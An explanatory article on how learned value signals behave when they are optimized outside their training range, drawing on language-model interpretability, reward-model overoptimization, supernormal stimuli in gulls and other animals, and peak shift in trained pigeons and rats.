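# Extrapolating learned value representations beyond the range seen in training

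## What it means to optimize a learned value signal

A value representation is an internal signal that represents how good or rewarding something is and that an observer can read as a number. Both brains and artificial neural networks have such signals. Evolution or learning fits each signal to a training range, the limited set of inputs or internal states that occurred while the signal was forming. Extrapolation is the signal's behavior outside that range. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) uses the word in much the same way, to mean prediction on a domain larger than the support of the training data (the set of inputs that training could have supplied).

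A gap in the training range does little harm as long as the learned signal is never used to score anything in it. Optimizing the signal means searching for whatever scores highest, which may well lie in the gap. Biologists have seen this problem with supernormal stimuli, artificial objects that draw a stronger response from an animal than the natural object for which the response evolved. It also occurs in reward models, networks that learn from human or other judgements to score outputs and then serve as a training target.

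### Reading a value as a number

Rustichini, Conen and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions*, recorded from single nerve cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eye sockets, while monkeys chose between two juices in varying amounts. Some cells' firing rates rose almost in a straight line with the value of one of the juices on offer. The slope was shallower in sessions with a wider range of values, so that the cell's full firing range always covered the values available. A cell's top firing rate therefore represents the highest value available in that session rather than a fixed amount of value. When the experimenters halved or doubled the range of one juice, the monkeys' exchange rate between the juices stayed the same (a mean ratio of 1.006 over 220 sessions, where a naive comparison of firing rates would have given about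 2), so some later stage of the circuit must correct for the rescaling. Predicting what such a signal does beyond its range requires accounting for changes in the range itself.

A neural network's internal state is a long list of numbers called activations. A language model computes one list for every token (a word or piece of a word) at every layer. Each list can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a high-dimensional space, called activation space. Moving in one direction through this space changes many activations at once, in fixed proportions. Much of this work assumes that many concepts people would recognize, such as sentiment or harmfulness, correspond roughly to directions in activation space. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) sets out this assumption, which is known as the linear representation hypothesis.

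If that holds, the same direction can be used for both reading and writing. For example, suppose a state has only two numbers, (3, 1), and the direction is (0.6, 0.8), which has length one. Reading means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, which gives the projection, 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6. Writing means adding a multiple of the direction to the state. Adding five times the direction gives (6, 5), whose projection is 7.6, five more than before. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner mechanisms of networks, lists monitoring (reading) and steering (writing) among that research's uses for safety.

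Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, built a direction of this kind for Qwen3-8B, a small open language model. They generated 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives only +1 or −1 as feedback. They took the first paragraph in which the player, now knowing the rule, gets it right at once, and subtracted the average activations before the rule-satisfying word from the average after it. On rules not used to build it, the axis separated activations after the word from those before it with a score above 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding the axis to the model's activations made the model backtrack less on mathematics problems and say more often that its answer would turn out right. The axis represents the prospect of success in the current attempt, which is narrower than goodness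 in general.

The same quantity may also be encoded in a few individual units. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) found in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* that fewer than 1% of the units in a layer were enough to predict whether a model would solve a problem. Setting the top 1% to zero in a single early layer cut one model's accuracy on a mathematics test from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37%, depending on the layer, while setting the same number of random units to zero had little effect. They call this preliminary, partly because the chosen units may overlap with units that have unusually large activations.

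Whether the reading keeps rising depends partly on how one measures it. A projection grows without limit as one adds more of the direction, but this follows from arithmetic and isn't evidence about the network. Jiang and colleagues instead record the cosine, which measures how closely the state lines up with the axis regardless of the state's length, and can't exceed 1. In the two-number example, the cosine goes from 0.82 to 0.97, and adding more of the direction can only bring it closer to 1.

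### Choosing, searching and writing

The mildest way to optimize a value signal is to pick the option that scores highest from a given set. An animal choosing between two eggs does this, and so does a program that generates twenty answers and keeps the one with the best score. This method can select an extreme option only if the set already contains one.

Searching for new inputs removes the menu. The usual method is gradient ascent. For each adjustable number in the input, compute how much the score would rise if that number went up slightly (all these slopes together are the gradient), shift every number a little in the direction that raises the score, and repeat. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, describe its use in designing proteins or materials from a fixed set of past measurements. One first fits a network f to the measurements, then freezes it and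 updates the design x:

x(next) = x + η × (gradient of f at x)

where η, the step size, is a small number. Training changes the network and leaves the data alone; here it is the other way round. Nothing in the formula refers to where the measurements lay. And the search often has a reason to leave them behind, since, as *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) points out, the data may cover the region of really good designs poorly.

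It is also possible to change a model's internal state directly instead of changing its input. In language models, this is called steering. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a well-known case unrelated to value. Researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge and held its activation at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model replied that it was the bridge. Steering can produce internal states that no ordinary input produces, and possibly some that no input could.

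### A straight line fitted to a curve

Suppose the true value of an amount x is x − x²/40. Sugar in a recipe might behave this way, since adding more improves the result up to a point and then makes it worse. True value peaks at 10 when x is 20 and falls back to 0 when x is 40. But the learner was trained only on amounts from 0 to 10, where value keeps rising from 0 to 7.5.

The least-squares line through those cases (the straight line with the smallest average squared error) is about 0.42 + 0.75x. It fits well. Its largest error is at the two ends of the range, where it is too high by 0.42, and in the middle it is too low by 0.21. But if we use the line to choose the best amount between 0 and 40, we choose 40, where the predicted value is about 30 and the true value is 0.

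Gradient ascent reaches the same point more slowly. The slope of the line is 0.75 everywhere, so with a step size of 1, a search that starts at 5 moves up by 0.75 each time. After 20 steps it happens to reach 20, the true optimum. The slope there is still 0.75, so the search continues, and another 27 steps take it to the limit of 40. Leaving the training range helped at first. True value more than doubled over the first 20 steps, and even at 30 it is no lower than the 7.5 at the edge of the training range. Somebody who checked early would have seen the method working. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes the same point about proxies for a goal, whose breakdown may not show at all under weak optimization.

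Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call the mechanism model insufficiency. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control.) A learner uses a simple formula because the more complicated terms are small in the region it has observed, and selection then moves to where those terms are large. In the example, the neglected term, x²/40, is at most 2.5 inside the range but reaches 40 when x is 40.

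A better fit does not by itself fix this. Reversing the sign of the line's errors at every point gives a bump, −0.42 + 1.25x − x²/20. The bump and the line score the same on any measure of the size of the errors between 0 and 10, yet an optimizer using the bump picks 12.5. With clean data, a learner could recover the true curve exactly, but it could also learn a curve that matches the true one up to 10 and then continues straight at the slope it has there, 0.5. An optimizer using that curve picks 40.

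| Fitted curve | Largest error, x from 0 to 10 | Its pick, x from 0 to 40 | Predicted value there | True value there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.42 | 40 | 30.4 | 0 |
| Bump with the line's errors reversed | 0.42 | 12.5 | 7.4 | 8.6 |
| True curve | 0 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| True curve to 10, then straight on | 0 | 40 | 22.5 | 0 |

So the data alone do not determine what the optimizer will choose. In a neural network, much of the rest depends on the design. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) fitted three small networks to the curve x² between −3 and 3. The networks differed only in the activation function, the simple formula that each unit applies to its summed input, and all three matched the curve almost exactly inside the range. Outside it, the network with ReLU units (zero below a threshold, a straight line above) continued in a straight line at its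 last slope, like the bottom row of the table. The network with sigmoid units, which saturate, levelled off at plateaus near 20 and 23. The network with GELU units, which are common in language models, kept climbing on both sides. Each GELU unit goes flat on one side, but the network contained units facing each way.

### The shapes a signal can take

For an optimizer the question is where the top is. With a peak inside the range, the signal is highest at something familiar, and pushing on it returns something ordinary. A displaced peak lies at something new, but at a finite distance, and the signal falls again beyond it; the bump that picks 12.5 is an example. In a continued rise there is no top, and the optimizer stops only where something external stops it. (A plateau like the sigmoid network's is a weaker relative of the continued rise: it gives no reason to go further and none to come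 back.)

*Reward Transport* (2026), a study of molecule generators, reports two of these shapes. Its generator has a control dial whose setting rarely went beyond 3 in training. One version targeted logP, which measures how much better a molecule dissolves in fat than in water. With the dial at 20, its molecules averaged 50 atoms and a logP of 14.4, while the training molecules had reached about 5.5. Another version targeted a drug-likeness score, which peaked with the dial near 7 and then fell, because extreme settings produce ever larger molecules and the score penalizes size. These results are measured properties of the molecules rather than a network's estimates, but they show that the shape can depend as much on which property is targeted as on how far the dial is turned.

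There is also evidence that large networks' predictions often do not diverge outside the training data. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that as inputs move further from the training data, predictions often drift towards a constant, roughly the best guess possible without seeing the input. Rocha and colleagues accept this finding and think the outcome depends on architecture. In their view, networks with bounded outputs or internal normalization tend to fall back to a constant, while plain regression networks with few inputs diverge. The finding offers limited reassurance about optimizing a value signal, because it describes how predictions tend to change as inputs drift, and searching for the highest score means searching for exceptions to that tendency.

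### Three questions for every case

One can tell whether the signal keeps rising outside its training range by examining the signal alone, without knowing what is truly good. Of the straight line and the bump, only the line keeps rising.

*Is what it points to still good?* Answering this requires a standard independent of the signal. In the example, that standard is the formula for true value. In real cases, the only standard available may be an animal's survival, a human's judgment or a measured outcome, and sometimes there is none. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a hypothetical case where the two questions have different answers. Longer responses were always better in the training data, so the reward model learns to reward length, and its score keeps rising with length after quality has stopped improving.

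A network can accurately represent how well things are going without acting to increase that value. In the straight-line example, whoever ran the search did the maximizing. Likewise, when an experimenter amplifies a direction inside a language model, the experimenter is the one raising the value. Jiang and colleagues found a hint of this distinction in Qwen3-8B. When they raised the value representation on one of several options in the user's message, the model did not pick that option any more often. They interpret the axis as reflecting the model's confidence in what it is doing, rather than how desirable it finds what it is shown.

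## Gull chicks and oversized eggs: supernormal stimuli in animals

Animal experiments are among the oldest evidence about preferences outside the range that shaped them. Researchers present objects to an animal and count how often a chick pecks at them, or note which of two eggs a parent rolls into its nest. This behavior is only indirect evidence of any value representation inside the animal. A chick may peck hard at an object because it expects food, or simply because the object triggers pecking.

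These preferences are mostly evolved, not learned. In several of the experiments, the chicks had hatched in an incubator or in darkness and had never seen a parent. The training range is therefore the range of objects the animal's ancestors met, and the training process was natural selection.

### The red rod

A newly hatched herring gull pecks at its parent's bill, which is yellow with a red spot on the lower half, and the parent brings up food. The Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen studied this pecking in 1947. Most researchers at the time emphasized learning, according to a *Nature* news report excerpted in *Taking science on faith* (2009), while Tinbergen argued that animals start life with instincts that already fit their surroundings. His team showed chicks a series of model heads, each slightly altered, to see how the change affected their pecking. Hailman (1962) used the same method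 with laughing gulls, moving each model in front of a chick for one minute and counting the pecks.

In 1950 Tinbergen and his co-worker Perdeck reported that herring gull chicks pecked more at some altered heads, such as those with a long, narrow bill, than at a normal one. The most effective object they found was a long, thin red rod with three white rings near its pointed tip. In a 2009 Cardiff University thesis, *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, Ross-Smith tested the rod on a close relative of the herring gull. Chicks pecked more at a model head with a ring drawn around its red spot than at one with a plain spot, but less than at the rod. Overall, they pecked about as fast at a flat card head as at a real one, so close resemblance to a parent seems to matter little at that age.

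The usual explanation is that redness, thinness, contrast and movement each prompt some pecking, and that these effects roughly add up, whether or not the whole object looks like a gull. Ethologists, the biologists who study animal behavior, call this heterogeneous summation. A real bill has moderate amounts of several features, so an object with more of each can easily draw more pecks. Like the straight line fitted to a curve, the sum reliably indicates where food comes from only within the natural range of those features.

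Arctic tern chicks show the same mismatch with bill colors that occur naturally. Quine and Cullen (1964), in *The Pecking Response of Young Arctic Terns*, found that chicks pecked more at a red bill tipped with black, which parents have only in winter, than at the plain red bill parents have in the breeding season. Adding a contrasting spot to a bill also increased pecking.

The clearest early counts of pecking come from Collias and Collias (1957), in *The Response of Chicks of the Franklin's Gull to Parental Bill-Color*. To test chicks more objectively than by holding models by hand, they placed each incubator-hatched chick in a box between two cardboard heads. The bills were lit from behind and flashed about 85 times a minute to imitate movement. Seventeen chicks pecked 3,150 times at a red bill and 633 times at a green one. Another 18 pecked 1,076 times at red and 143 times at white. The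 white bill let through about twice as much light as the red, and the green about half as much, so the chicks weren't just choosing the brighter or the dimmer bill. Parents in this species have red bills, and the chicks preferred red without having seen a parent.

### Black, red and a corrected result

Tinbergen's first experiment used models with a yellow bill and patches of various colors. In the data he published in 1948, the chicks pecked more at a black patch than at the natural red one. Black had therefore caused trouble for Tinbergen, but Collias and Collias did not offer a black bill.

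Tinbergen later blamed a flaw in his method. He had shown the red-patched model more often than any of the others, and chicks may lose interest in something they see repeatedly, so he adjusted the figures. In later accounts he left out the adjustment and described an experiment that had shown every model equally often, which he had never done. Carel ten Cate, a biologist at Leiden, compared these accounts with a summary of the original data that was still at the university. Machteld (2013), a former student of ten Cate's, reprints the abstract of his essay, which describes publications growing more and more detached from the data and raises the possibility of expectancy bias, the tendency to find the result one expects. In a news report reposted on *Life in Newburgh on Ythan*, ten Cate says that many small steps added up to a large one.

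Ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues repeated the experiment with replicas of the models in *Tinbergen revisited* (2009). They first followed the original design, showing red more often than the other models, and red again did not rank first. When they showed all the models equally often, red ranked first and the others kept the same order as before. The chicks had lost a disproportionate amount of interest in the red model because they saw it more often. Tinbergen had guessed the flaw correctly, but he had presented his guess as a finding.

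The dispute is about which spot color chicks prefer, and it doesn't affect the result with the rod. But the repeat experiment does show that the strength of a response to an object can depend on how often the object is shown. Showing one model more often was enough to move it out of first place in the ranking, and an animal that met an exaggerated object every day might also come to respond to it less.

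### Eggs larger than any gull lays

A herring gull rolls an egg back into its nest when the egg lies just outside. Gerard Baerends, a student of Tinbergen's, and Rudolf Drent used this habit to test which eggs gulls preferred. Ruwet (1999) reports in *L'univers du goéland argenté* that they offered the birds pairs of artificial eggs over twelve breeding seasons between 1951 and 1974. According to the University of Groningen, Baerends decorated about two hundred of these eggs, including giant and square ones, for a colony on the island of Terschelling.

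*The Herring Gull and its Egg*, a monograph published in 1982, presents the results. In a review of it, Delius (1984) reports that the dummy eggs ranged from half to twice the length of a normal egg and that gulls were more likely to retrieve larger ones. The attraction had no clear peak over that range, even though an egg of twice the normal length and the same shape has eight times the volume.

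There was also a weaker tendency to prefer the normal size. Baerends and Drent attributed this to fear, because the gulls behaved as if the larger dummies alarmed them. If they are right, attraction kept rising with size, but a separate wariness of large objects held the birds back. An observer who saw only which egg a gull chose could mistake this for a single preference that peaks at the normal size, and would then wrongly predict what the bird does once it gets used to large dummies.

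Size, shape, color and speckling each added to an egg's appeal, as the features of the bill do for chicks. Gulls preferred green backgrounds, then brown, yellow, blue and red, and they liked many small dark speckles. A ranking this definite suggests that color and speckling matter to the birds, though less than size, even though they hardly matter according to the university's own summary. When the researchers combined several of the preferred features in a green, densely speckled dummy 50% larger than a normal egg, gulls preferred it to real eggs. The result is stronger because plain dummies that imitated natural eggs did worse than real ones, for reasons Delius finds poorly explained, so the preferred features had to outweigh whatever handicap came with being artificial.

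Tinbergen reported supernormal responses to eggs in oystercatchers and greylag geese in 1951, so the effect is not unique to gulls. The preferred egg doesn't benefit the parent in any of these species, because a dummy never hatches. Gulls also have no way to produce the bigger eggs they choose.

### Where the response levels off or turns back

The preference for larger eggs keeps growing with egg size, but a preference for red need not grow with the intensity of the red. In *Brightness Dependence of Colour Preferences in Herring Gull Chicks*, Delius and Thompson (1970) let chicks approach one of two lit panels, one red and one green, and varied the brightness of each over a tenfold range. The chicks chose red in 81% of trials at the two brightest settings, and in 75% and 69% at the two dimmer ones. With only 16 trials at each setting, those differences are well within chance. A second experiment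 with more trials gave percentages between 58 and 65, again with no trend. Delius and Thompson suggest that the pathway for red is saturated, meaning it already responds at full strength to dim light, so brighter light adds nothing. Green, by contrast, was least attractive at middling brightness.

Results for the size of the red spot are less consistent. Chicks in Ross-Smith's tests pecked less at small or blurred spots but did not distinguish between medium and large ones. *Begging response of gull chicks to the red spot* reports that larger spots drew more pecks. Neither experiment used spots larger than those on wild adults, so neither shows whether a giant spot would draw even more pecks.

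Of the supernormal stimuli recorded in animals, the one furthest from nature is probably a dummy butterfly. In 1958 the German biologist Dietrich Magnus published experiments in which he showed male silver-washed fritillaries paper females fixed to a rotating arm. A real female is dull orange with black spots and flutters gently. According to Learn Butterflies' *Adult : Mate Location and Courtship*, the most attractive dummy was plain orange, up to four times the size of the male, and flickered about 120 times a second. Learn Butterflies is a hobbyist website. Ross-Smith also cites Magnus for a supernormal response to faster wing flashes, but through a later review, so the direction of the effect is better supported than the exact numbers.

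Evolution alone may not have produced the fritillary's color preference. *Butterflies as Signal Receivers*, an Oxford thesis, found that the butterfly prefers highly saturated orange in both mates and flowers. Retinal recordings ruled out the explanation that its eye is simply more sensitive to orange. The thesis describes the preference as not genetically determined and could not rule out learning.

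Male green bottle flies also respond to flashes from a female's wings, but they prefer the natural rate. *How flies are flirting on the fly* reports that the wings of young females, which males look for, flash about 178 times a second, and that males chose lights pulsing at that rate over both slower and faster ones. Their preference peaks inside the range, while the fritillary's preference for the same kind of signal seems to have no nearby peak.

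Newer work on domestic chicks suggests that a preference for larger objects can depend on their color. Freeland, Emmerson and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing preferences for adult versus juvenile features in young animals*, hatched chicks in darkness and then let them choose between one large moving square and five small ones with the same total area. These squares were the first things the chicks saw. When the squares were red, 35 of the 46 chicks that made a choice went to the large one first. When the squares were yellow, the preference disappeared. Sixteen chicks went to the large square first and 24 to the small ones, a difference that could easily be chance, and another 22 never left the middle of the box.

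Color also mattered more than size when the two conflicted. Chicks offered a large yellow square and five small red ones spent only about 28% of their choosing time at the large square. Freeland and colleagues had predicted that red and large would work best together, because hens are larger than chicks and have redder heads. But the squares don't test exaggeration, since the large one was about 11 centimeters across, much smaller than a hen. A 1970 experiment that they cite comes closer to testing it. Chicks responded most to balls 10 to 20 centimeters wide and less to balls of 5 centimeters or of 25 and more, so their preference declined above a size not far from the mother's.

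### Why a chick might prefer a rod

Tinbergen and Perdeck thought the rod only seemed unnatural, because a newly hatched chick crouches in the nest and looks up at its parent's bill from an odd angle that might make the bill appear long and thin. Ross-Smith tested this idea and found little support for it.

She found more support for the food explanation. When offered things to eat, her chicks tended to choose items that shared the rod's white stripes, red color or thin shape. A preference that evolved for finding food may also affect how chicks peck at bills. If so, the rod is outside the range of parents' bills but perhaps within the range of things that gull chicks evolved to peck at, which would make the case much less of an extrapolation than it looks. An evolved preference may serve two functions, and an experimenter who knows about only one could misjudge its training range.

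The neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran has proposed instead that the preference is an accident of how the chick's nervous system is wired and has no use of its own. Ross-Smith's experiments could not rule this out.

### What selection leaves alone

Whichever account is right about the rod, there is a general reason to expect odd preferences outside the natural range. Natural selection acts on how well an animal does on average, over everything it meets:

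average success = sum over all objects of (how often the animal meets the object) × (payoff from its response)

An object that no animal ever meets has a frequency of zero, so it adds nothing to the sum, however foolish the response to it would be.

Suppose some gulls inherit the rule "retrieve eggs of normal size" and others inherit "the bigger the better". In a colony where nothing egg-like is much larger than an egg, both kinds of gull retrieve their own eggs and raise equally many chicks, so selection favours neither rule. Now suppose one nest in a hundred each generation has a large round stone beside it, and a gull that prefers size sits on the stone and loses its whole clutch. Gulls with the second rule now raise 1% fewer chicks. A rare error like this can be enough for selection to remove the rule, provided the error does serious harm and keeps happening. In the simplest model of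 inheritance, the share of gulls with the second rule falls from a half to under 1% in 500 generations.

Biologists call preferences that survive in the untested region "hidden preferences", and some occur in nature. Males of the frog *Physalaemus pustulosus* add a suffix to their mating call. Females of a related species, *P. coloradorum*, prefer calls with the suffix even though their own males never produce it. In 1993 Arak and Enquist showed with simple neural networks that such biases can arise without serving any purpose and can then drive the evolution of signals. This may have happened with gull bills. California and Armenian gulls have a black stripe next to the spot, and Ross-Smith infers from the family tree that the stripes came after the spots, so parents' bills may have evolved toward what their chicks already preferred. She also suggests that this process has a limit, because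 an overly stimulating bill would make chicks waste energy on pecking and keep them from turning to the food.

The green bottle fly fits this account for fast flashes, but less clearly for slow ones. The wings of young males flash about 212 times a second, those of old females 235 and those of old males 266, so a male that preferred faster flashes would often chase the wrong fly. But males also reject lights that flash more slowly than young females do, and none of these groups flashes that slowly. Perhaps males that accepted slower flashes would chase other insects, or perhaps the response to some signals peaks whether or not anything penalizes overshooting.

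Delius points out that herring gulls, unlike some other birds, are under little selective pressure to recognize their eggs precisely, and finds it surprising that such arbitrary preferences are so definite. Weak selection explains why a preference for giant green eggs has persisted, but not why gulls developed it.

Learning can partly correct these responses within an animal's lifetime. Among Ross-Smith's wild-reared chicks, the heavier and presumably older ones pecked less at flat card heads and more at realistic ones. But learning can also have the opposite effect. Herring gulls that had incubated a peculiar dummy egg later preferred to retrieve that kind, unless this conflicted with a strong inborn preference. Training can also produce displaced preferences, as in peak shift, which some researchers regard as one end of a continuum with the supernormal response at the other.

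### Cuckoo calls and barn swallows

The common cuckoo lays its eggs in other birds' nests, and its chick gets rid of the host's eggs or young, so the foster parents lose their own brood. Yet a single cuckoo chick's begging calls stimulate reed warblers as strongly as a whole brood of their own, and red-winged blackbirds also bring more food when they hear these calls.

Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood-Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, expected the same from barn swallows, which cuckoos parasitize only occasionally. Over three seasons in northeastern China, they placed a speaker near each nest and counted the parents' feeding trips during an hour of silence, an hour of swallow nestlings' calls and an hour of calls from cuckoo chicks raised by Oriental reed warblers. They played the cuckoo calls at about 90 nests. Both parents made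 fewer trips during these calls than during silence or swallow calls, but the drop was clear in males and weaker in females. In the last season they also played the calls of a cuckoo raised by swallows, and only the males fed less in response.

The result has some weak points. The cuckoo recordings were three to six decibels quieter than the swallow recordings, which might explain why they drew less feeding than swallow calls but not why they drew less than silence. The hour of silence always came first, so changes in the birds over the day may have affected the comparison with silence, although playback order was considered in the analysis. All the swallow-raised cuckoo calls came from one chick, recorded on a phone.

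If the drop is real, it is hard to explain as selection correcting a harmful mistake. At this site cuckoos had laid in 62 of 373 warbler nests, while an earlier survey of 349 swallow nests found no cuckoo eggs. Selection against responding should therefore have been much stronger in warblers, yet the calls work on them. Tian and colleagues think the calls are adapted to the cuckoo's main host and fail on others. Unlike a painted rod or a plaster egg, a cuckoo chick's call can evolve as the host's response changes, because selection favors chicks that get their foster parents to bring food.

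## Peak shift and intensity: how trained preferences extend to new stimuli

Biologists can only infer which objects shaped the gull chick's preferences, because natural selection formed those preferences long before anyone could observe the process. In laboratory training, the experimenter chooses which stimulus brings food and which doesn't, then measures the animal's response to stimuli it has never encountered.

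### Pigeons and colored lights

Discrimination training means rewarding an animal for responding to one stimulus but not to another. In an experiment published in 1959, Hanson gave pigeons food for pecking a small disc lit at a wavelength of 550 nanometers, a yellowish green. Control birds saw only that light during training. Four other groups also saw an unrewarded light, at 555, 560, 570 or 590 nanometers. Hanson then showed the birds a range of wavelengths and counted their pecks.

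The control birds pecked most at 550 nm. In the groups given discrimination training, the peak moved away from the unrewarded light to a shorter wavelength, at which pecking had never been rewarded. This displacement, called peak shift, was larger in the groups whose unrewarded light was closer to 550 nm.

Animals can respond much more to a new stimulus than to the ones used in training. In an abstract reprinted in Behaviorist Book Club's *ABA Fundamentals*, Weiss and colleagues (1992) report that all their pigeons pecked most at a color beyond the rewarded one. In one group, which had learned to peck simply because a color signalled food, the birds pecked 24.5 to 64.9 times a minute at the new peak, 33% to 80% more than at the training colors.

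The psychologist Kenneth Spence had proposed a mechanism for such a shift in 1937, more than twenty years before Hanson's experiment. Reward builds up a tendency to respond, which is strongest at the rewarded stimulus and weaker for stimuli that resemble it less. Lack of reward builds up an opposite tendency around the unrewarded stimulus. The response is the difference between the two. If both tendencies are bell curves, and the unrewarded light is at 560, the response to a wavelength x might be:

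response(x) = exp(−(x − 550)²/450) − 0.5 × exp(−(x − 560)²/450)

The positive curve has a height of 1 and the negative curve a height of 0.5. Both have a width (standard deviation) of 15 nanometers, and 450 is twice the square of 15.

| Wavelength | Positive curve | Negative curve | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| 530 | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.34 |
| 540 | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
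| 545 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| 550 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 560 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 570 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.01 |

The response peaks near 545 nm, about 7% above its value at 550, because the positive curve is almost flat around its peak while the negative curve is still steep there. Moving from 550 to 545 lowers the positive tendency by about 0.05 and the negative one by about 0.10. By 540 the gain is gone, and at 520 the response is only a fifth of what it was at 550. An optimizer using this signal would pick a color that the pigeon had never been rewarded for, only five nanometers from the rewarded one.

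The 7% depends on the negative weight. Raising the weight from 0.5 to 0.8 puts the peak near 542 nm and makes it 33% higher than the response at 550 nm, an increase at the low end of what Weiss and colleagues measured. The weight also affects whether the model matches Hanson's ordering of the groups. At a weight of 0.5, the shift grows from 0.5 nm to 3.5 and then 4.8 nm as the unrewarded light moves from 590 to 570 to 560 nm, but it shrinks to 3.8 nm when that light is at 555 nm. At a weight of 1, the shifts are about 1, 6, 10 and 13 nm, which matches Hanson's order.

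Whatever the weight, subtraction can't raise a response above what reward alone would produce, yet Hanson's discrimination-trained birds pecked more at their peaks than the control birds did at theirs. Grossberg (2020), in *Developmental Designs and Adult Functions of Cortical Maps in Multiple Modalities*, also combines a positive and a negative bell curve, but in a network that limits its total activity, so a curve that subtraction has narrowed can become taller. Work on ants raises a doubt about the bell curves themselves. In *Olfactory experience shapes the evaluation of odour similarity in ants*, a positive curve fitted to ants that had learned a single odor, combined with a negative one, only partly accounted for how ants responded after discrimination training.

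Spence's model also implies that aversions shift in the same way as preferences, so the least attractive color should lie beyond the unrewarded one. This is hard to see in birds that already hardly peck at the unrewarded color. Guttman (1965) therefore first rewarded pigeons for pecking at 19 colors between 510 and 600 nanometers, then trained them to tell 550 from 560. The initial training raised responses to all the colors, and the pigeons clearly pecked least at a color beyond the unrewarded one.

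The peak does not shift when unrewarded stimuli lie at equal distances on both sides of the rewarded one, because the two negative curves push it equally in opposite directions. *When time matters*, a conditioning study that used this design, predicted no shift for this reason and cites an earlier human experiment that found none. The shift therefore depends on where the unrewarded stimuli lie. If they are all on one side, nothing in training opposes a shift toward the other.

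### When more of the same keeps working

Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003), in *A century of generalization*, reviewed a hundred years of experiments on how animals respond to stimuli that differ from familiar ones, and found two patterns. When a change rearranges a roughly constant amount of stimulation, as a change of hue or pitch does, responses peak close to a familiar stimulus, and the peak is not much higher than the response to the familiar stimulus itself. On intensity dimensions such as loudness or brightness, where a change adds to or subtracts from total stimulation, the response often keeps rising, and some new stimuli draw considerably stronger responses than familiar ones.

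According to the review, these patterns hold for insects, fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, including humans. They hold across senses and behaviors, such as feeding and drinking, and for both inherited and learned responses. Ghirlanda and Enquist conclude that the patterns probably arise from general properties of nervous systems, or because there are few workable strategies for coping with novelty.

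Huff, Sherman and Cohn (1975) trained one group of rats to respond to noise at 78 decibels but not at 87, and another group to do the reverse. In both groups, the response rose from the unrewarded level to the rewarded one and kept rising past it. Rats rewarded for responding to the quieter noise therefore responded even more to noise below 78 decibels. The direction of the increase depended on the training, so a general liking for loud noise can't explain it.

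Similarity also can't explain why an animal would respond more strongly to a new stimulus than to the rewarded one. If animals responded to stimuli according to how much they resemble the rewarded one, the rewarded one would get the strongest response, because nothing resembles it more than it resembles itself. In *The Geometry of Stimulus Control*, Ghirlanda and Enquist use overlap instead of similarity. They describe each stimulus by the activity it causes in the cells of a sense organ. To calculate the overlap of two stimuli, they multiply the two activity levels for each cell and add up the results. By this measure, a more intense version of a stimulus can overlap with the original more than the original overlaps with itself.

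One example is a network with four input units. Two become more active as a tone gets louder, up to a maximum of 1. The other two respond to the walls of the cage, which never change. The rewarded tone produces activations of (0.6, 0.6, 0.3, 0.3), and a quieter, unrewarded tone produces (0.4, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3). The network scores any new stimulus by its overlap with the rewarded pattern minus its overlap with the unrewarded one.

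The rewarded tone scores 0.90 − 0.66 = 0.24, and the unrewarded one scores 0.66 − 0.50 = 0.16. A tone that drives the first two units to 0.8 scores 0.32, although it was not used in training. The walls contribute the same amount to both overlaps and cancel out, so the score rises linearly, by 0.04 for every 0.1 of extra activity. It stops at 0.40 only because the units can't go above 1. If the quieter tone is the rewarded one, the score falls as activity increases, and silence gets the highest score.

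Hue works differently from intensity because each color-sensitive cell responds most to one wavelength. Changing the wavelength excites some cells more and others less, so total stimulation stays about the same, and no stimulus of equal intensity can overlap with the rewarded one more than it overlaps with itself. This is why training on a single color, or on a tone against silence, produces a peak at the trained stimulus. Jenkins and Harrison (1960) found this in pigeons rewarded for responding to a 1,000-hertz tone but not to silence. Tones far from 1,000 hertz drew no more responses than silence did. An unrewarded stimulus nearby shifts the peak to one side, but the overlap still falls once a stimulus excites a different set of cells. When many cells have bell-shaped sensitivity curves, the overlap is roughly bell-shaped too, so the network produces something close to Spence's subtraction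 without having it built in.

Ghirlanda and Enquist show that their model's response score always increases along the straight line that runs from the unrewarded pattern through the rewarded one and beyond, whether or not total stimulation changes. They propose a test with two lamps, in which an animal is rewarded when the left lamp is dim and the right one bright, but not when the brightnesses are swapped. The two patterns are equally intense, yet the model predicts the strongest response when the left lamp is dimmer and the right one brighter than in training. The prediction fits a 1937 experiment in which ringed plovers preferred dummy eggs with black speckles on white to their own eggs, which have dark brown speckles on light brown. The experimenters tried no other contrasts, so the result doesn't show whether the preference keeps growing as contrast increases.

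More elaborate versions of the model have matched the evidence fairly well. Ghirlanda (2002), in *Intensity generalisation*, compared several simple models and found that they could reproduce the intensity data only if their inputs resembled what sense organs do closely enough. Ghirlanda and Enquist (2007), in *How training and testing histories affect generalization*, tested a simple network on findings it had not been built to explain. The network reproduced how peak shift changes when animals learn a discrimination with hardly any errors and when testing continues without reward.

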